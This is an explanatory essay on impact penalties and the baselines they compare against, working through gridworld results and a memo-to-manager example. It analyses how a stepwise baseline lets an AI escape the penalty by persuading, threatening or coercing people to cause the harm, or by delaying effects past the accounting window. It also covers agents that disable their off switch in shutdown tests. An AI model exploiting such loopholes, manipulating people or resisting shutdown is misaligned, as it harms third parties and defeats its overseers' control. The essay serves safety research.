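# Stepwise inaction baselines and AI impact that passes through influenced people

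## Impact penalties and the default they compare with

An impact penalty reduces an AI agent's reward according to how much the agent has changed the world. It is meant to discourage side effects, which are changes the task did not require. The standard example is a robot that must cross a room quickly and has a vase in its path. If the reward depends only on speed, the robot breaks the vase. A rule against breaking vases would not protect other objects, and nobody can list in advance everything an agent should leave alone. A general penalty for disturbing things would make such a list unnecessary.

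An impact penalty measures change from a default. The choice of default hardly matters with one robot and one vase, but it matters a good deal when an agent's effects pass through people. Suppose an AI writes a memo that raises the chance that a manager, Dana, signs for a demolition at a warehouse from 5% to 90%, and the demolition would do damage of 100 on some agreed scale. The AI's penalty then depends on whether the default is a world without the memo or a world in which Dana has already read it.

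Research on the subject is about a decade old. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed "avoiding side effects" as one of five practical research problems. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) looked for a general definition of low impact that would keep even a very powerful AI from modifying the world extensively. Two teams then turned the idea into penalties that a learning agent can compute. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), at the AI company DeepMind, published theirs in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, and Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) published theirs in *Conservative Agency*. Most of the vocabulary comes from these two papers.

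### The penalised reward

The setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each time step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$, a full description of the environment at that moment. The agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, and the environment moves to the next state. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and the aim of training is to find the policy that collects the most reward over time. One of the actions, the no-op, has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. An agent that takes the no-op is idling.

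With an impact penalty, the agent receives at each step

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the state the action led to, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline, the default state for the same moment. The deviation measure $d$ expresses their difference as a number, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that number is weighted relative to the task.

Krakovna and colleagues use an omelette to explain why one would subtract a penalty from the reward rather than forbid irreversible actions. An agent cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs, so a ban would rule out the task, however large its reward. A penalty allows the agent to break the eggs if the reward is large enough. At a suitable $\beta$, the penalty is larger than the reward for the few seconds the robot would save by walking through the vase, but much smaller than the reward for the omelette.

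The formula doesn't specify the baseline or the deviation measure, and designers can choose them separately. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, found that this general form, with its scaling factor, covers most proposals in the literature.

### Measuring the deviation

The crudest deviation measure is how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible and stays there, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more without any further penalty.

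Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues introduced, counts lost options instead. It goes through every possible state of the environment and compares how easily the agent could get there from the actual state and from the baseline state:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\big)$$

$S$ is the set of all states, and $R(x; y)$ measures, from 0 to 1, how reachable $y$ is from $x$. In the undiscounted version, $R(x; y)$ depends only on the chance of ever reaching $y$. In the discounted version, each step shrinks it by a factor (0.99 in the experiments), so a state that takes longer to reach counts as less reachable. Because of the maximum with zero, the agent is penalized only for losses of reachability, not for gains.

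In a small example from the paper, a room holds two vases, which gives four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. The agent can initially reach all four. After it breaks the first vase, it can no longer reach "both intact" or "only the second broken", so the undiscounted deviation from the untouched room is 2/4. Breaking both vases leaves one reachable state and a deviation of 3/4. With $\beta = 10$, the penalty for breaking the first vase is 5 points. If the agent loses a point per step, this penalty is enough to justify a four-step detour, but it is far too small to keep the agent from a goal worth 50 points.

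Attainable utility, from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set $\mathcal{R}$ of auxiliary reward functions, and the measure records how much the agent's ability to pursue each of them has shifted:

$$d_{AU}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|} \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big|V_r(s'_t) - V_r(s_t)\big|$$

$V_r(s)$ is the most reward of kind $r$ that the agent could collect from state $s$ onwards. The auxiliary goals need not resemble anything people care about. Turner and colleagues drew them at random and found that five were enough in their small test worlds. They attributed this to a correlation between goals, because breaking expensive equipment or wedging a crate in a corner interferes with many of them.

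Because of the absolute value bars, the formula penalizes the agent for gains in ability as well as losses. Penalizing gains matters because the agent could disable its off switch. It can achieve nothing once it is off, so disabling the switch increases its ability to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply to that increase.

For all their differences, the two measures have the same subject. They count what the agent itself could still reach or achieve.

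### Three baselines

The obvious default is the **starting state**, the world as it was when the agent began. This works if nothing changes unless the agent changes it. Otherwise, it penalizes the agent for everything that happens, even the movement of a clock's hands. Krakovna and colleagues built a toy world to show the consequence. A conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish one square further after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry customer eats it at the end of the belt. The agent's task is to reach a goal square, which it can do equally fast whether it leaves the dish alone or knocks it off the belt. The starting state contains the uneaten dish. Once the customer eats it, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it, and gets the same penalty as if it had destroyed the dish itself. The agent therefore does better by knocking the dish off the belt, which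 keeps it from being eaten. This is interference, which means stopping events or other people's actions only to keep the penalty low. Researchers call it clinginess when the agent restrains people.

The **initial inaction baseline** removes that incentive. It is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent gets no penalty for that. Armstrong and Levinstein had earlier proposed a similar baseline, a world in which nobody ever turned the AI on.

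A second conveyor belt example shows a problem with this baseline. The belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt. Because the vase breaks in the idle world, the intact vase counts as a deviation from the default, and the agent incurs a penalty at every step from the rescue onward. The agent can stop the penalties by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt to break, after which the two worlds match again. Undoing one's own effects to return to the baseline is called offsetting. Here it defeats the purpose of the task, though it is desirable in some other tasks.

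Turner and colleagues introduced the **stepwise inaction baseline** to stop this. It is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its latest action, with everything earlier left in place. The baseline is reset at every step. When the agent lifts the vase off the belt, it receives one penalty, at the same moment as it collects the reward. At the next step, the default is a world with the vase safely off the belt, so putting it back would be a new deviation with a new penalty. To catch delayed harm, the baseline also needs a forecast called an inaction rollout. Turner and colleagues also chose this baseline because they wanted the default to allow for the responses of other agents in the environment, including humans.

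The no-op causes a problem for all inaction baselines. If the agent is driving a car along a winding road, doing nothing causes a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that such an agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the default outcome is already a crash. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna added that the real world, unlike toy worlds, has no well-defined no-op.

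### The gridworld comparison

The DeepMind paper first appeared in June 2018, and a 2019 revision added attainable utility. The revised version compares every combination of baseline and deviation measure on small grids. In a third test, alongside the two with belts, a box blocks the way to the goal. The short route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets permanently stuck, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable.

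The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a separate estimate for each pair of state and action. Each trained for 10,000 episodes, exploring less and less over the first 9,000 and not at all in the last 1,000. The authors averaged the results over 20 random seeds. A perfect model of the environment supplied the outcomes of idling. A performance function hidden from the agents measured how well they did what the designers wanted, scaled so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. For each penalty in each environment, the authors tried eight values of $\beta$, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one with the best score.

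The authors tuned each penalty's scale on the same score they then used to judge it. A failure is therefore strong evidence, because it means none of the eight settings avoided the bad behaviour, while a pass shows only that at least one of them did.

For the two measures that count options, the results were these:

| Baseline | Sushi belt | Vase belt | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Fails: agent removes the sushi | Passes | Passes |
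| Initial inaction | Passes | Mostly fails: agent puts the vase back | Passes |
| Stepwise inaction | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The crude measure, difficulty of return, failed the box test with every baseline. It passed the sushi test even with the starting state as the baseline, but only because the agent can never return to the starting state in that world, so the penalty is always at its maximum, whatever the agent does. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, the researchers' own summary, acknowledges that this was arguably a pass for the wrong reason.

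The table has "mostly" because undiscounted relative reachability also passed all three tests with the initial inaction baseline. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so this version of the measure doesn't penalize it, which leaves nothing to offset. But it also ignores every other reversible change. Krakovna and colleagues concluded that a penalty meant to cover reversible changes too has to use the stepwise baseline.

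Turner and colleagues ran a separate comparison on five gridworlds, with agents that planned nine steps ahead. The baselines behaved the same way. The variant with the starting-state baseline stopped a pallet that was moving on its own, and the variant with the initial inaction baseline rescued the vase and then put it back. Attainable utility with the stepwise baseline passed all five tests.

The two teams wrote their code independently, so a programming error is an unlikely explanation for these results, but they used some of the same tiny environments. The vase test also depends on an odd reward, which is paid once for the rescue and never withdrawn if the vase later breaks. Krakovna said in her AXRP interview that rewarding the agent for every moment the vase stays intact would remove the incentive to put it back, and that the test had become less convincing for that reason. The agent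 also couldn't persuade anyone of anything in these environments, and the customer at the end of the sushi belt, for example, eats whatever arrives.

Still, researchers widely adopted the stepwise baseline because it had done best on the tests available. Lindner and colleagues reported in 2021 that recent work mainly used one of the two inaction baselines. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, considered the same three candidates and chose the stepwise one for the reasons Turner's team had given. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, built attainable utility into a design for agents that accept correction, using a no-op as the baseline. In November 2026, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* still described comparison with a no-action default as typical of the side-effects literature. Krakovna had already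 changed position in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), which recommends idling from the start of the episode as the default.

One reason for choosing the stepwise baseline was that it "ensures that not acting incurs zero penalty", as Turner and colleagues put it. The baseline is the state that idling would have produced, so if the agent does idle, the actual state matches the baseline and the deviation is zero under any of the measures above. Forecasting later effects does not change this, since both forecasts start from the same state. Under the initial inaction baseline, an idling agent is penalized for as long as its past actions make a difference. The stepwise baseline goes back only one step, so an agent that idles incurs no penalty at that step, whatever it did earlier and whatever is now happening as a result.

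## Letting people's reactions into the default, and the loophole this opens

When people are present, there is a good reason not to penalize an agent for the results of its earlier actions, even though this sounds like a design mistake. People respond to what an AI does by reading its reports, changing their plans and starting projects they would otherwise have left alone. If all these responses count as the AI's impact, the AI can lower its penalty by preventing them.

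### Why an AI would restrain people

An AI might be given the task of curing patients who would die if it did nothing. Over the following years, the cured patients drive cars, cut down trees and break things. The initial inaction baseline counts all of these effects as deviations, because the patients would have died if the AI had done nothing from the start. The AI could avoid much of the penalty by curing the patients and then confining them where they can't affect anything. It could also keep the cure secret, since publishing it would change more.

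The initial inaction baseline keeps the agent from interfering with the sushi customer, but it protects only what people would have done without the AI. Anything people do because of the AI still counts against the AI, and a useful AI leads people to do many things they otherwise wouldn't.

A world in which the AI never did anything is also an odd standard. If people built an AI and it did nothing, they would probably conclude that the design had failed and try another one, so the default would include whatever the next AI did.

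The stepwise baseline avoids both difficulties. Once the patients are well, their recovery and what they do afterwards are part of the default, so the AI incurs no penalty for the trees they cut down. Confining them would be a new departure from the default and would incur a penalty, so the AI now has an incentive to leave them alone.

Correction is the human reaction that matters most for safety. Turner and colleagues treat agent design as a back-and-forth in which people watch the agent, notice a mistake and change its reward function. An AI that is penalized for whatever people do after watching it has a reason to keep them from noticing its mistakes. The same paper matches each baseline with an assumption about how the world comes to be in good order. A designer who uses the starting state assumes that someone arranged the world suitably before the agent began. One who uses initial inaction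 assumes that suitable processes were already under way. The stepwise baseline fits a world whose processes keep adjusting to the agent, which is why it is meant to allow for human responses. Turner repeated the passage three years later in a doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

### Turner's three settings

Alexander Turner worked out much of the reasoning in 2018, a year before *Conservative Agency*. An earlier proposal of his permitted a list of approved changes and penalized all others, whoever made them. This made the agent clingy, so Turner asked which effects an agent should be held responsible for when it shares the world with someone else.

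The game has two players, a machine and a person, and the person can represent everyone other than the machine. Each turn, both choose an action, and either may do nothing. Let $E(h, m)$ be the set of all effects, immediate and delayed, that result if the person follows $h$ and the machine follows $m$, where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Turner assumed that the machine predicts people and physical consequences perfectly, can identify every decision-maker who matters, and reasons soundly about what would have happened otherwise.

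In the simplest setting each player chooses once. The machine has two buttons in front of it, and one of them razes a city for a tiny gain. It should answer for

$$E(h, m) \setminus E(h, \varnothing),$$

which are the effects that occur if it acts and do not occur if it idles. The person has no later turn in which to respond, so this comparison isolates the machine's own effects, including the long-term ones.

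In the next case, the players choose repeatedly, but earlier moves never change which moves are available later or what those moves do. The person can now watch the machine and change what they do in response. For example, the machine might press a loud button, and the person, on hearing it, might press another one that floods a field. If the machine had idled, the person would have heard nothing and the field would have stayed dry, so the simple comparison attributes the flood to the machine. Turner's remedy was to keep the person's response in the default. If $h|m$ is what the person does after seeing the machine carry out $m$, the default becomes $E(h|m, \varnothing)$, in which the machine idles but the person behaves as if it had acted. The flood then occurs in both worlds, so it no longer counts as a difference between them.

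This remedy fails in the general case, where one player's move can open up options for the other. Suppose the machine pushes a vase to where the person can reach it, and the person decides to smash it. In the default, the person still acts as if the vase were within reach, but it isn't, because the idle machine never pushed it. The vase therefore survives in the default, and the breakage counts against the machine after all.

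Turner's answer was to compare one step at a time. For each step $t$, the machine runs two simulations. In one it follows its plan through step $t$ and then idles, and in the other it stops a step earlier. An effect counts against the machine if it appears in the first simulation but not the second, and also occurs at the same time when the machine carries out the whole plan. The second condition is for plans that look dangerous if interrupted. Someone who pushes a vase off a table and catches it has broken nothing, but a simulation that stops after the push shows a broken vase. Because effects have to match in time and detail, the machine is also still penalized for extra damage that an approaching asteroid would have done anyway. The number of simulations grows with the number of steps, not the number of people.

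When the person smashes the vase, both simulations start after the push, so the vase breaks in both. For the machine to escape the penalty altogether, the earlier comparison, made at the moment of the push, must also leave out what the person does next. Turner's scheme leaves this out on the grounds that people make their own choices. The machine is then penalized only for its own effects, not the person's, and has no incentive to restrain anyone.

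### Getting people to cause the effect

If a person's effects never count, the machine can avoid the penalty by getting the person to do the damage. Turner described this loophole alongside the derivation and later called it scapegoating. If the machine can reach the person only from outside, it can threaten something terrible unless they carry out its plan. If no such barrier protects the person, it can coerce them more directly.

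Turner did not think a better formula would simply remove the problem, and placed impact penalties on a scale. At one end, the agent is penalized for everything that follows from its actions, including what other people do, so it gains by taking away their freedom to act. At the other end, it is penalized only for its own effects, and the designer has assumed that nobody can corrupt the people around it. An agent with good aims seems to stay harmless under the second kind of penalty, since it protects objects from other people only as far as its own plans require, but one with bad aims avoids the penalty by influencing people to act for it. Adding a penalty for getting rid of people would be hard to implement reliably and would leave other kinds of coercion open.

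To close the gap, a designer would have to distinguish a machine that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase from one that does something, after which someone decides to break a vase. Turner wanted a test that did not depend on judging which kinds of influence are acceptable, but had none to offer. This is an old problem about responsibility, which also arises when one person talks another into starting a forest fire. Turner suspected that a better scheme, if one exists, might resemble the Shapley value, a game theory rule that divides a joint result among the players according to what each adds on average.

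Krakovna liked the step-by-step comparison and suggested extending it to anything in the environment that reacts to the agent, human or not. But Krakovna also saw that it gives the agent an incentive to channel its effects through humans, which could be very bad. Krakovna was less sure about the other end of Turner's scale, because holding people in stasis is itself a very large effect. An agent held responsible for human reactions would also be responsible for that effect, and might do better by influencing people less, which is what designers would want. Turner did not see how to count "stopping people from having effects" as an effect without also giving the agent a strong reason to offset.

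Krakovna's doubt is reasonable for people who would have been free and active without the AI, because confining them moves the world far from the default. It is less reasonable for the cured patients, who would have died under the initial inaction baseline. A patient who lives in confinement and affects nothing outside leaves the rest of the world closer to that default than one who goes home. So the danger of stasis seems greatest where the AI has done people the most good.

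Krakovna also proposed describing the choice as a tradeoff, in which the stepwise comparison prevents offsetting but permits manipulation, while comparison with a world of complete inaction tends to do the reverse. Krakovna wondered whether some combination of the two could avoid both problems.

### The memo to Dana, step by step

The warehouse example shows how large the gap can be. The AI sends its memo at step 0 and idles from then on. Dana signs for the demolition by step 2, with a probability of 90% where it would have been 5%, and the building falls at step 3. For simplicity, let the deviation measure report damage on the same scale as the example, and let the AI make no forecast. If Dana signs, the steps look like this:

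| Step | What happens | Default for that step | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI sends the memo | Dana has no memo | Near 0 |
| 1 | The AI idles while Dana reads | The same | 0 |
| 2 | The AI idles and Dana signs | The same | 0 |
| 3 | The AI idles and the building falls | The same | 0 |

At step 0 the two worlds differ by one document in Dana's inbox. From step 1 onwards they don't differ, because the memo is in both. The expected damage is $0.90 \times 100 = 90$ with the memo and $0.05 \times 100 = 5$ without it. The AI has raised the expected damage by 85 and incurred almost no penalty.

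Doing other work at steps 1 to 3 makes no difference, since the demolition goes ahead in the default too. A larger weight $\beta$ doesn't help either. The penalty for the demolition is zero at any weight, and at step 0 a larger weight would equally increase the penalty for a memo about parking spaces, which changes Dana's inbox just as much.

Relative reachability and attainable utility account for future effects, but only by measuring the AI's own options. Just after sending the memo, the AI could still withdraw it and keep the warehouse standing, so it has lost very little. That option disappears when Dana signs. But the penalty compares acting with idling at each step, and the AI is idling when she signs, so the option disappears from both sides of the comparison and the loss is not penalized.

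Turner and colleagues calculated a similar case in which an agent will be shut down unless it disables an off switch within its first two steps. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives one point for every step the agent stays on, with each step counting for 0.4% less than the one before, as in their experiments. Disabling the switch immediately is worth 250 points, and idling for a step before disabling it is worth 249. The one-step comparison therefore gives a penalty of only 1 for an action that makes the difference between 250 points and almost none. In the experiments, the agent using this comparison left the off switch alone only when the penalty's weight was so high that the agent never went to the goal in any of the test worlds. Forecasting what follows from each action fixes the off-switch case, and it can likewise include the expected demolition in the memo's penalty at step 0.

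The plain version is still in use. Tong and colleagues compare the value of acting with the value of idling at a single step, without simulating the idle future. Their gridworlds also contain another person, trapped in a vat that the agent can smash. In the basic version of this test, agents with only the task reward and a side-effect penalty on changes in their own abilities rescued the person about 0.3% of the time. Adding a separate reward for improving the other person's situation raised this to 99.8%. This experiment doesn't test the loophole, though, because the trapped person never moves and so can't act on a suggestion. The human in one of Turner and colleagues' worlds can't either, because they only pace back and forth.

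### Commitments that outlast the AI's silence

The gap in the warehouse example depends on Dana going ahead after the AI has stopped talking. If Dana would instead drop the plan as soon as the AI stopped pressing for it, the AI would have to send another message at step 2 to get the signature. The default for that step would then have no signature, so the signature would count as an immediate effect of that message. The stepwise baseline therefore counts influence that the AI has to keep exerting but misses influence that continues without the AI, and commitments vary in how well they last without further pressure.

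If Dana has only promised the job to a contractor, the plan depends on Dana's conscience and the contractor's expectations. Dana can still back out and lose some reputation. A signed contract is harder to abandon because other people enforce it. Even if Dana regrets the idea by the next morning, the building will still come down unless someone pays to cancel.

Nobody enforces a changed belief, and a colleague with better figures might correct it. But it can also outlast a contract. If the memo has convinced Dana that old warehouses are worthless, Dana may sign for the next one too, without further prompting from the AI. Threats also work through belief. An AI that does nothing from now on will never carry out its threat, but Dana doesn't know that and signs anyway, so the default includes the signature.

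Whether a delegated task continues without further input from the AI depends on how complete the instructions are. A demolition crew that has the plans and the keys will finish the job. If the crew must phone the AI for approval every morning, it will stop on the first day it gets no answer, so each approval is a new action with its own effects.

Some of these distinctions appear in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), which proposes insuring AI agents by charging them for each risky action before they take it. The charge is the difference in risk between the action and a "safe default" fixed in advance by the insurance contract. For sending an email, the default is saving a draft. An action counts only if it changes something on an agreed list, which can include messages to third parties and legal commitments, and the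 agent cannot undo the change freely and immediately on its own. The memo to Dana would count once the AI sent it. Chen's examples of what might be on the list don't include beliefs, but an email that changes a belief is covered.

Chen's charge depends on losses at the end of the period, so it doesn't miss delayed damage the way the plain stepwise baseline does. But Chen warns that the scheme doesn't automatically stop an agent from acting through proxies, and leaves this to the contract, for instance through rules that treat related parties as one. People's reactions can also enter the default less obviously, because one of Chen's safe defaults replaces paying an invoice with drafting the payment for someone to approve. In the warehouse example, the corresponding default for ordering the demolition is drafting an order for Dana to sign. If the draft is persuasive enough that Dana signs 90%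 of the time, the default already carries an expected damage of 90, and an AI that orders the demolition outright adds only 10.

### The same gap without a person

This loophole does not require a person. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. Right after the action the vase is intact, so there is little to penalize. By the time it falls off the end and breaks, the default also contains the broken vase. Like Dana's signature, the belt carries the effect forward while the agent does nothing. Krakovna noted that any chain of events too complex for the agent to model would work equally well, and that an agent would have an incentive to route its effects through such chains.

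The loophole therefore comes from resetting the default at every step, and acting through people is one of several ways to use it. People differ from the other routes because designers had a reason to want their reactions in the default. Designers can hold the agent responsible for the broken vase without worrying that it will restrict a conveyor belt's freedom, but holding it responsible for Dana's decision brings back the incentive to restrain Dana.

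Even in the belt example, a designer can't solve the problem by penalizing the agent for putting the vase on the belt. Krakovna pointed out that in a vase factory, the belt may carry the vase to the next stage of production, so the agent should put it there. The agent has to know where this particular belt leads. Sending memos to managers is ordinary office work too, and sending the demolition memo differs from sending any other only in what Dana is likely to do after reading it.

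## The view that influence should be charged when it is exerted

If the AI can estimate how Dana will respond to the demolition memo, it can be penalized for the damage when it sends the memo, before the loss becomes part of the stepwise baseline. On this view, the baseline is sound and needs only a forecast. That forecast is the inaction rollout, and *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* notes that designers who use the stepwise baseline usually add one.

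### Two forecasts for each action

For each action, a model of the environment runs forward twice. One run begins with the action and the other with a step of idling, and in both the agent idles after the first step. The penalty depends on how much the two runs differ. In the warehouse example, the building falls in 90% of the futures that begin with the memo and in 5% of those that begin without it.

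Turner and colleagues compare the two runs at a single moment chosen in advance. Let $s_n^{a}$ be the state at time $n$ if the agent takes action $a$ now and idles afterwards, and let $s_n^{\varnothing}$ be the state at that time if it idles throughout. Apart from a scaling factor, their penalty is

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|} \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big|V_r(s_n^{\varnothing}) - V_r(s_n^{a})\big|,$$

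with $n = 9$ in their experiments. This is simple to compute, but Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that it misses whatever happens after time $n$. They replaced the single moment with a discounted sum over the whole forecast, which they call the rollout value of a state:

$$RV_x(s_t) = (1 - \gamma) \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x\big(s_{t+k}^{(t)}\big)$$

Here $s_{t+k}^{(t)}$ is the state after $k$ steps of idling from $s_t$, and $V_x$ is the quantity the deviation measure uses, such as how reachable state $x$ is or how much of goal $x$ the agent could achieve. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The weights add up to 1, so the rollout value is an average in which near moments count more than distant ones. The penalty compares the rollout value after the action with that after idling.

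An average also includes temporary effects. If the memo leads Dana to close the warehouse for three days, a comparison at a single much later time misses the closure because the warehouse is open in both runs. Turner's first version of attainable utility, from 2018, handled such cases by using the larger of an immediate penalty and a long-term one.

In the warehouse example, suppose the measure counts damage directly, at 0 while the building stands and 100 once it is down. Time 1 is the first moment after the memo, and the building is down from time 3 onwards. The two runs therefore agree at times 1 and 2, then differ permanently by an expected 85. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted sum is $85 \times 0.9^2$, or about 69.

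| Forecast used at step 0 | Charge for the memo |
|---|---|
| One comparison at time 2, before the demolition | 0 |
| One comparison at time 3 or later | 85 |
| Discounted sum, factor 0.9 | about 69 |
| Discounted sum, factor 0.99 | about 83 |

A measure of the AI's own options would register the memo slightly sooner, once the forecast extends to Dana's signature, because the AI can't withdraw the memo after that.

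### The shutdown test

The best-known evidence for rollouts is Correction, the gridworld in which Turner and colleagues ran the off-switch case. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal square, but it can't get there in the two steps before shutdown unless it disables the off-switch. A yellow light gives one step's warning. The designers wanted the agent to leave the switch alone and fail the task, and they recorded a hidden penalty of 2 points if it disabled the switch.

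The plain one-step comparison charged only 1 of the 250 points at stake, because an agent that idles for one step can still disable the switch at the next. In a rollout, the agent idles through both steps, shuts down and can achieve nothing afterwards, so the charge for disabling the switch now is the full 250.

Seven agents took the test:

| Agent | Default | Forecast to step 9 | Pays for gains in ability | Left the switch alone |
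|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | None | No | No | No |
| Attainable utility, learned without a model | Stepwise inaction | No | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility | Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility | Initial inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility | Starting state | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Stepwise inaction | Yes | No | No |
| Relative reachability | Initial inaction | Yes | No | No |

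The most relevant comparison is between the second and third rows. The planner in the third row used the same auxiliary goal estimates, discount factor and penalty weight as the learner in the second, so the forecast is the most likely reason for the different result. The remaining rows show that a forecast isn't enough by itself, since planners penalized only for losses still disable the switch. Using the starting state as the baseline doesn't prevent this either, because the agent could still have disabled the switch in that state.

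Turner and colleagues found that the length of the rollout made little difference, provided it was long enough to include the relevant events. In this world the relevant event was two steps away and certain to happen, and the planners had a perfect model of it. The test therefore showed that a forecast can fix the one-step comparison when the consequence is certain. Krakovna and colleagues couldn't report a result for the stepwise baseline because their method of computing rollouts requires a world without chance, and the shutdown world involves chance. The method would also not apply to the example of Dana, who signs nine times out of ten.

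### When the charge is complete

A single memo followed by silence is an easy case. A real assistant sends hundreds of messages, and its influence on Dana may build up gradually. This raises the question of under what conditions the charges for all these messages add up to the harm.

Let $V(s)$ be the expected final damage if the AI idles from state $s$ until the end. At each step, charge the AI the difference between where its action leads and where idling would have led:

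$$c_t = \mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t] - \mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, \varnothing]$$

Idling from $s_t$ until the end means idling for one step and then idling from wherever that leads. The second term is therefore just $V(s_t)$, and each charge is the expected change in $V$ over one step. When the charges are added up, every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels out. After $T$ steps, what remains is

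$$\mathbb{E}[c_0 + c_1 + \dots + c_{T-1}] = \mathbb{E}[\text{final damage}] - V(s_0).$$

Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. In the warehouse example, $V$ is 5 at the start and 90 after the memo. The AI's penalty is 85 at step 0 and zero afterwards, which equals the expected damage of 90 minus the starting value of 5.

The AI can't lower its total charge by splitting the memo into ten hints. If each hint raises the chance of a signature by 8.5 percentage points, each adds a charge of 8.5. The result also holds if the AI keeps working when it was forecast to be idle, because any further influence is charged too. But the equation holds only on average. In the one case in ten where Dana reads the memo and doesn't sign, the AI has still been charged 85, although the building is still standing.

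A similar sum appears in *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), which describes a penalty by Charlie Griffin and colleagues that charges an agent at each step for the change in its distance from a baseline. The intermediate changes cancel, so the total depends only on how far the final state is from the baseline. Reward shaping, in which designers add small rewards for progress to help an agent learn faster, relies on the same cancellation.

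The derivation requires a negative charge whenever the AI lowers the expected damage. Because $V(s_0)$ is fixed before the AI acts, an AI that minimizes its total charge minimizes the final damage, whoever causes it. Dana had a 5% chance of signing without any memo, so the AI would get a charge of −5 for making sure that Dana never signs anything. The stepwise baseline was meant to prevent this interference.

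The published measures give no refunds, whether they charge only for losses, like relative reachability, or for changes in both directions, like attainable utility. Under both rules, the total charge can exceed the net harm but never fall below it. Suppose the AI sends the memo and then a retraction that brings Dana back to 5%. The total charge is zero with refunds, 85 if the measure charges only for losses, and 170 if it charges for changes in both directions. An AI that has been charged for the memo therefore has no reason to retract it. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* gives this as its main objection to rollouts.

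### Short horizons and discounting

If the forecast stops before the building falls, the AI is not charged for the demolition at step 0. It is not charged later either, when the demolition comes within range, because by step 1 both runs already include the memo and therefore the demolition.

Naiff and Goel accordingly list the length of the window as one of two main problems with this kind of baseline. The right length is hard to choose. A contract names a completion date, but a changed belief can affect Dana's decisions for years. An AI that knows the window's length can also plan around it, for instance by recommending a contractor with a long waiting list. In 2018 Turner listed delaying an effect until after the accounting period as a tactic for beating the penalty. Turner's design then used fixed periods, and Turner noted that it would catch less and less of the long-term effects as the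 end of a period approached.

A very long horizon can also make any action, even a memo about parking, seem to transform the world if each forecast follows a single course of events. In Naiff and Goel's example, lifting a finger disturbs the weather, which delays a conception by a few seconds, so a different person is born. Lindner and colleagues warn that an agent in such an environment will either do nothing or, with a smaller penalty weight, cause real side effects that the penalty doesn't distinguish from noise. They suggest comparing probabilities averaged over all outside disturbances instead of individual courses of events, though in 2021 they knew of no implementation. The function $V$ in the derivation is already an average of this kind, so the parking memo receives almost no penalty, but a designer then has to compute averages over everything that might happen for years.

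Discounting avoids choosing a cutoff but charges the AI too little. In the warehouse example, the AI is charged about 69 and never charged the other 16. The discounted difference made by the memo grows as the demolition approaches, from about 69 at time 1 to 76.5 at time 2 and 85 at time 3. But these increases happen while the AI idles, so they belong to the default and are not charged.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) finds a comparable leftover in reward shaping. It divides the added reward into a part for progress and a part that exists only because of discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, the second part is a hundredth of the potential (the quantity whose changes are rewarded) at each step, but over an episode of 324 steps it can add up to 3.24 times the potential. It also rewards or penalizes the agent for standing still, depending on where the designer sets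 the potential's zero point.

With an impact penalty, the shortfall grows as the delay gets longer. If the demolition comes 250 steps after the memo, about a year of working days, a discount factor of 0.99 per step reduces the penalty from 85 to about 7. The AI would therefore avoid most of the penalty if the same contractor with the long waiting list did the work.

### Wrong forecasts of Dana

Suppose the AI underestimates Dana's willingness to sign and forecasts a 20% chance after the memo, when the true chance is 90%. The AI is charged 15. By step 2 it can see Dana looking for a pen and corrects its forecast to 90%. The correction applies to both runs, because the memo is in both, so the remaining 70 is never charged. An overestimate makes the charge too high. With a forecast of 95%, the AI is charged 90, which is 5 too many, and the published measures never subtract the excess later.

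Turner worked through a case in 2018 that shows a benefit of the same resetting that spares the AI a penalty for misjudging Dana. An agent initially puts the chance that a person will switch it off at 0.1%. When it sees the person bring out the off switch, it revises that chance to near certainty, so its default becomes a world in which it is off. Disabling the switch would be a large departure from that default. The scaled penalty would be 1.9, and anything above 1 rules an action out, so the agent lets itself be switched off. An agent that kept its original forecast would have had a reason to resist in order to preserve the future it had expected.

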